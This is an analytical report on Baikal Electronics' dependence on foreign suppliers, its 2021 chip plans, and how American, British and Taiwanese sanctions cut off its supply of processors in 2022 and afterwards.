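Baikal answered doubts about its independence by saying that ten of the eleven steps in creating its processors took place in Russia. The eleventh step was presumably manufacture. In October 2025 Evdokimov was still saying that no Baikal processor could be produced in Russia without international cooperation, according to www1.ru's *Producing Baikal processors in Russia turned out to be impossible* (2025).

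The claim may well be true as a count of steps. Engineers in Russia wrote the specification, assembled the blocks, simulated the circuit and laid it out, all of which takes skill even with a purchased Arm core. But a step done in Moscow can still depend on a foreign supplier. The engineers placed and routed Baikal-M with software from Synopsys, in California, and much of the design they were placing belonged to Arm, in Cambridge.

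Counting the steps also gives each one the same weight, although the eleventh needs by far the most capital. Vakshtein's estimate that more than 70% of the cost of such chips went abroad is more informative.

The company's figure of 1.5 million person-hours of development work is harder to accept. prog.world describes Baikal-M as the work of about 50 engineers over three years. A full-time working year in Russia has about 1,970 hours, so 50 people would have worked roughly 300,000 hours in that time, a fifth of the company's figure. Reaching 1.5 million hours in three years would have taken about 250 people, three times Baikal's staff in 2019.

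Even if 70 engineers had worked only on Baikal-M from the start of 2014 to the end of 2020, they would have worked about 970,000 hours. That is still less than the reported total, which could include contractors or work on other chips.

### The plans of late 2021

In December 2021 Baikal presented plans for Baikal-L and Baikal-S2, both with newer Arm cores than its earlier chips. Baikal Electronics' *Baikal-L* (2021) specifies a 12 nm chip with four Cortex-A710 cores at up to 2.5 GHz and an Arm Mali-G52 graphics unit, and states that battery life will be at least eight hours.

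Baikal Electronics' *Baikal-S2* describes a far more ambitious server processor, a 6 nm chip with 128 Neoverse N2 cores, Arm's design for large data centres, running at more than 3 GHz. It would have eight DDR5 memory controllers and 192 lanes of PCI Express 5.0, two generations newer than the version in Baikal-M. The company expected five to six times the performance of Baikal-S and planned to build the processor from chiplets, several smaller dies in one package, which no Russian company had done before.

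The timetable called for samples of Baikal-L in early 2023 and volume production a few months later. Samples of Baikal-S2 were to follow at the end of 2024, with production in the second quarter of 2025. Baikal's record gave little reason to rely on these dates. Its January 2016 roadmap promised samples of Baikal-M that year and of Baikal-S by the end of 2017, but they arrived about three and four years late, respectively.

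Both chips would have deepened Baikal's dependence on foreign suppliers. The company reportedly had no production licence for the chips' cores, it needed new interface blocks for both nodes, and almost no foundry except TSMC could offer 6 nm.

Baikal Electronics made one move away from foreign licensing. It planned to give each chip a Russian control core based on RISC-V, the open instruction set, and saw its new tie to CloudBEAR as the basis for developing such cores. The first project was a certified trusted boot system, which checks that nobody has tampered with the software before the main processor starts. A Russian-owned core in that role would have mattered to security-minded state customers, and no foreign licensor could have taken it away, but it would not have replaced any of the Arm cores that did the computing.

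Baikal also planned to enter artificial intelligence, first with supercomputer accelerators that would combine Baikal-S with technology from Esperanto, and later with AI chips of its own. According to the same presentation, Baikal had taken a stake, apparently in Esperanto, and was licensing all the main technologies. Esperanto was a San Francisco start-up that designed AI chips with RISC-V cores, according to RISC-V International's *Esperanto Technologies Raises $58 Million For 7-Nanometer AI Chips*. RISC-V's open instruction set did not protect Baikal here, because an American company still owned the chip design built on it.

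Baikal later formed its own AI chip division, which a former MCST employee thought might need three years and 2 billion roubles, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian Baikal Electronics Set to Take on Nvidia with AI ASICs*. Esperanto closed in July 2025. Its buyer, Ainekko, has since released the design of a chip with more than 1,000 cores under an open licence, according to Peddie in *Ainekko acquires Esperanto IP*. Russian engineers can now use that design without asking permission, but Esperanto developed it for 7 nm, which is far beyond what any Russian factory can make.

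## How did export controls reach each link, and what did the 2022 cut-off reveal?

The United States, Britain and Taiwan each had authority over a different part of Baikal's supply chain, and by the end of June 2022 all three had used it. The American rule stopped deliveries of chips that TSMC had already made. British sanctions did the most harm to chips that Baikal was still designing. Taiwan's export limits came last, months after TSMC had stopped supplying Baikal, and made it harder for deliveries to resume.

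### How an American rule covered a chip made in Taiwan

A Baikal-M could travel from TSMC's factory to Moscow without ever entering the United States, so ordinary American export controls did not cover it. The foreign direct product rule closed that gap by extending the controls to goods made abroad with specified US technology, software or equipment. Washington had already used such rules against other targets. The version for Russia took effect on 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) sets out its conditions. For Baikal-M they worked like this:

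1. The chip had to be of a kind that the United States controls. The rule leaves out the catch-all class of ordinary goods known as EAR99. Baikal-M was not in that class, because the American control list names microprocessors with a clock speed above 25 MHz.
2. American technology had to have played a part in making it. One way to meet this condition was for the chip to be the "direct product" of controlled US software or technology. The other was for the factory, or a major piece of its equipment, to be the product of such technology, even if another country had built the equipment.
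3. The seller had to know that the chip was going to Russia. TSMC plainly did, since a Moscow company had ordered it.
4. The seller's country had to be one without an exemption. The first list of exempt countries had 32 names: the 27 members of the European Union, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Taiwan was not among them.
5. TSMC therefore needed an American licence. The department's policy was to refuse, with a few exceptions for matters such as flight safety and humanitarian need.

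The factory test in the second step mattered most. Even if Baikal had designed its own cores and used no American software, its chips would still have been made partly with American machines. MCST did design its own cores, and it lost access to TSMC at the same time as Baikal did. Switching to another foundry would hardly have helped, because every large foundry uses some American equipment, and those in exempt countries had to follow their own governments' controls on Russia.

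The rule also required a licence for shipments to "any destination" if the seller knew that the finished item would end up in Russia. TSMC therefore could not avoid the requirement by sending Baikal's dies to a packaging firm in a third country and leaving the last shipment to someone else.

### When the deliveries stopped

TSMC suspended sales to Russia and companies known to supply it in February 2022, according to Exovera. Urusov likewise writes that the halt came almost immediately after the invasion. Some accounts instead date the last shipment to 25 March, but that date is hard to trace to a first-hand source.

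The two dates may be compatible. The Bureau of Industry and Security let goods covered by the new foreign product rules continue if they were already aboard a carrier on 26 March and the seller had a firm order for them. Sellers abroad thus had about a month to ship goods they had already sold. TSMC could have stopped taking orders in February and still lawfully shipped goods to a Russian customer on 25 March, which might explain the later date, though this is only a guess.

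A shipment to Baikal itself that late would have been legally riskier, because the United States had by then listed the company by name. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Further Imposition of Sanctions Against Russia With the Addition of Certain Entities* (2022) added Baikal to the Entity List, effective 3 March, and exempted only goods in transit on that day. BlackSeaNews' *Baikal Electronics*, a database entry on the sanctions against the company, gives the date as 9 March, when the notice was published.

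The notice listed 91 parties, all on the grounds that they had supported Russia's security services, armed forces or defence industry. MCST was also listed, as was NM-Tech, the successor to the bankrupt chipmaker Angstrem-T. The United States was therefore also restricting supplies to one of the few Russian factories that might have become an alternative to TSMC.

Baikal's chips already needed a licence before 3 March, so the listing changed little for TSMC, but it mattered more for Synopsys. The February rule required a licence for software in the control list's electronics and computing categories, while the listing covered every item subject to American export rules and allowed no exceptions. The February rule's exception for software updates applied only to civilian users in Russia owned by companies from the United States or certain partner countries. Baikal did not qualify, so it could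 no longer lawfully get new tools, fixes for old ones or new interface blocks.

### Britain's sanctions and Arm

Britain was one of the 32 exempt countries, so the foreign direct product rule did not require a licence for Arm's exports from Cambridge. The Entity List still applied to any Arm technology of American origin, but it was up to the British government to regulate Arm's other dealings with Baikal.

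Baikal was one of 63 entries that Britain added to its asset-freeze list on 4 May 2022, according to *Financial Sanctions Update. Russia* (2022). Ministers used an urgent procedure that let them rely on an ally's sanctions, here Canada's of 8 April. Lursoft's *Baikal Electronics JSC* reproduces the official reason, which was that Baikal was one of Russia's largest chip "manufacturers" and did business in a sector of strategic significance to the Russian government. Baikal had never manufactured a chip, but the reasoning did not depend on that and would have applied to almost any sizeable Russian electronics company.

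An asset freeze is a financial sanction rather than an export control, but it restricted Arm more than an export control would have. Urusov explains that British companies could no longer provide services to Baikal or accept payment from it. The licences for Baikal-M and Baikal-S remained valid, although Arm could presumably no longer collect any royalties due under them. Baikal could not get the new licences that its planned chips still needed.

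The British measure probably changed little in practice, because by May Baikal had no foundry for the chips it was allowed to make. The sanctions would start to matter only if Baikal found another foundry.

### Taiwan's limits

Taiwan introduced its own limits on chip exports to Russia in June 2022. According to Urusov, they covered chips with a clock speed above 25 MHz, more than 144 pins, or an arithmetic logic unit (the circuit that does whole-number calculations) with an access width of 32 bits or more.

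Baikal-M exceeded all three limits. Baikal Electronics' *BAIKAL-M* gives the chip's clock speed as 1.5 GHz, sixty times the limit. The chip uses Armv8-A, a 64-bit version of the Arm instruction set, so its arithmetic units are twice the width that triggered the control. Its two memory controllers need 128 pins for data alone, because a standard memory channel has 64 data lines. Its sixteen PCI Express lanes need four pins each, or 64 more. That makes 192 pins, not counting those for power, memory addresses and other functions.

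Tom's Hardware describes the limits differently, writing that Russian companies could still buy 32-bit processors from Taiwan that ran at no more than 25 MHz and performed no more than 5 billion floating-point operations a second (5 GFLOPS). On Urusov's reading, such chips would have been banned simply for being 32-bit. The difference matters for very simple controllers but not for Baikal's processors, which exceed both limits. An eight-core Baikal chip at 1.5 GHz would reach 12 GFLOPS even if each core performed only one operation per cycle, and the Baikal-T reaches about 9.6 GFLOPS at 1.2 GHz.

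The clock limit would have excluded even much simpler products, such as Milandr's 80 MHz general-purpose controller. In effect, Taiwan was refusing to supply Russia with almost any processor designed in the past few decades. The ban did not depend on American machines or policy, so TSMC would still have needed its own government's permission if Washington had relaxed its rule.

| Link | Government | Measure | Effect on existing chips | Effect on future chips |
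|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication at TSMC | United States | Foreign direct product rule, 24 February 2022 | Deliveries stopped, including chips already made | Covered other foundries that use American equipment |
| Export from Taiwan | Taiwan | Limits on chip exports, June 2022 | Barred all three Baikal processors | Barred practically any modern processor |
| Packaging abroad | United States | Same foreign direct product rule, applied to shipments between production stages | Unpackaged dies could not move on to Russia through a third country | Same |
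| Design tools and interface blocks from Synopsys | United States | Software controls, 24 February; Entity List, 3 March 2022 | None on finished layouts, but no lawful updates for correcting them | No new tools or blocks |
| Processor cores from Arm | United Kingdom | Asset freeze, 4 May 2022 | Existing licences remained valid | No new licences |

### What Baikal lost

According to www1.ru, Baikal's chief executive, Andrey Evdokimov, said in October 2025 that more than 150,000 "produced or partially produced" processors were still in Taiwan and that nobody had returned the company's money. At around $50 each, the price implied by Baikal's 2021 orders, they would have cost about $7.5 million. Elsewhere he said the processors had been "seized", but his longer account suggests a less formal situation in which the supplier holds the goods and may not hand them over.

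Most of what Baikal lost was probably "partially produced" stock, Baikal-M dies still waiting for packaging at the end of 2021. If packaging had kept pace with fabrication, many of them could have reached Russia before the invasion.

A figure of 300,000 withheld processors also circulates, but it is probably a mistake. Gizchina's *Russian Company Cancels Production Of Baikal-S Processors Because Of TSMC's Refusal* says Baikal had planned to order 300,000 processors from TSMC by the end of 2022. Someone may have mistaken that plan for a loss. Evdokimov, who had every reason to describe the damage in full, put total orders at only a little over 200,000.

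Tom's Hardware reports that Baikal had ordered 15,000 Baikal-S processors, and that the order was cancelled before mass production began. The company therefore had no server chips to sell, even though it had a working processor, the right to use its cores and a customer base that the state had promised to create.

The stock held in Taiwan was nearly twice the roughly 85,000 processors that Baikal had delivered by the end of 2024. Evdokimov puts deliveries before the spring of 2022 at about 60,000, which leaves about 25,000 unexplained, since TSMC had made all 85,000 before 2022. Some may have reached Russia as bare dies for local packaging, and others may have arrived late. The two totals may also count different things.

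The cut-off also made computer makers lose confidence in Baikal. Gizchina, citing the newspaper Kommersant, quotes an industry manager who considered it too risky to design a new computer around a processor with such unreliable supplies.

### What Baikal could replace afterwards

Baikal-T is the clearest evidence that fabrication was the hardest link to replace. It contains no Arm cores, and its finished design had been in production for years before the sanctions. Rostelecom, Russia's largest telecoms company, wanted to use it for filtering internet traffic in November 2026, so there was still demand. But Dexter (2026) reported in *«Ростелеком» хочет фильтровать интернет-трафик при помощи процессоров Baikal-T* that the chip was no longer in production. The lack of a factory to make it explains this better than Britain's ban on new Arm licences or the loss of design tools.

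Packaging defects spoiled about half of the processors packaged in Russia, according to reports in 2024. Better-adjusted machines and more experienced staff might have fixed those defects, but they would not have enabled a Russian factory to make a 28 nm die.

Tom's Hardware's *Despite restrictions, Russia allegedly finds new way to produce sanctioned 48-core Baikal-S* raised the possibility that the roughly 1,000 Baikal-S processors that reached Russia in late 2024 came from new production. One suggestion is that Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, made them. This inference is somewhat plausible, because SMIC has a process of roughly the right generation and the cut-off was more than two and a half years earlier, long enough to redesign a chip for a new foundry. Baikal also reportedly expected SMIC to make its later processors, Baikal-L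 and Baikal-S2.

The cost makes the suggestion hard to believe. Koposov estimated that moving a processor model would cost 5 billion roubles, or 5 million roubles for each of the 1,000 chips. Even a fifth of that would be too much for such a small batch. The move would make sense only as the start of a much longer run, but a year later www1.ru reported that Baikal was taking orders for Baikal-M and Baikal-L, with no mention of Baikal-S.

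SMIC also had a strong reason to refuse. The foreign direct product rule covered its factories as well as TSMC's, and in March 2022 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, threatened to essentially shut the company down if it supplied Russia.

The other explanation is that the batch was leftover stock. According to TrendForce, Vasily Shpak, by then a deputy industry minister, said in the autumn of 2024 that recent deliveries of Baikal processors included products that had been stuck abroad before reaching Russia. He was speaking of Baikal's processors in general, and it is not known whether TSMC had made as many as 1,000 Baikal-S chips before it stopped. Still, this explanation is the more likely of the two, because it requires no secret redesign and comes from an official in a position to know. If it is right, the batch is not evidence of whether Russia can get more.

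A new foundry would not have been enough, because Baikal was also short of staff. In October 2025 Evdokimov said that some important posts could take years to fill. He gave the example of senior engineers in physical design, the work of placing and connecting a chip's circuits, and thought Russia could count them "on the fingers of two hands". A company needs such engineers to move a finished processor to a different foundry. Evdokimov still hoped to supply several tens of thousands of processors by the end of 2025 and more than 100,000 in 2026, and said that the international market offered places other than Taiwan to make them. Baikal's delivery record is a reason for some scepticism about those targets.

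The products that did go ahead were much simpler. Evdokimov said that mass production of a microcontroller, a small chip that runs a single device, had begun in April 2025. Baikal's microcontrollers, sold as Baikal-U, use RISC-V cores and so need nothing from Arm, but they cannot run an office computer. According to CNews, the company announced in September 2026 that it was expanding the range.

Baikal was also designing Baikal-AI-E1, an AI processor that it hoped would match Jetson Orin, a small computer that Nvidia sells for robots and similar machines. Dexter (2026), in *«Байкал Электроникс» готовит Baikal-AI-E1*, reported in October that the main computing unit was already working, though only on programmable chips. Engineers normally load a design onto such chips to test it before having it manufactured. These test versions are slower and far more expensive than a finished processor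 would be, so Baikal would again have to find a foundry before it could sell the Baikal-AI-E1.
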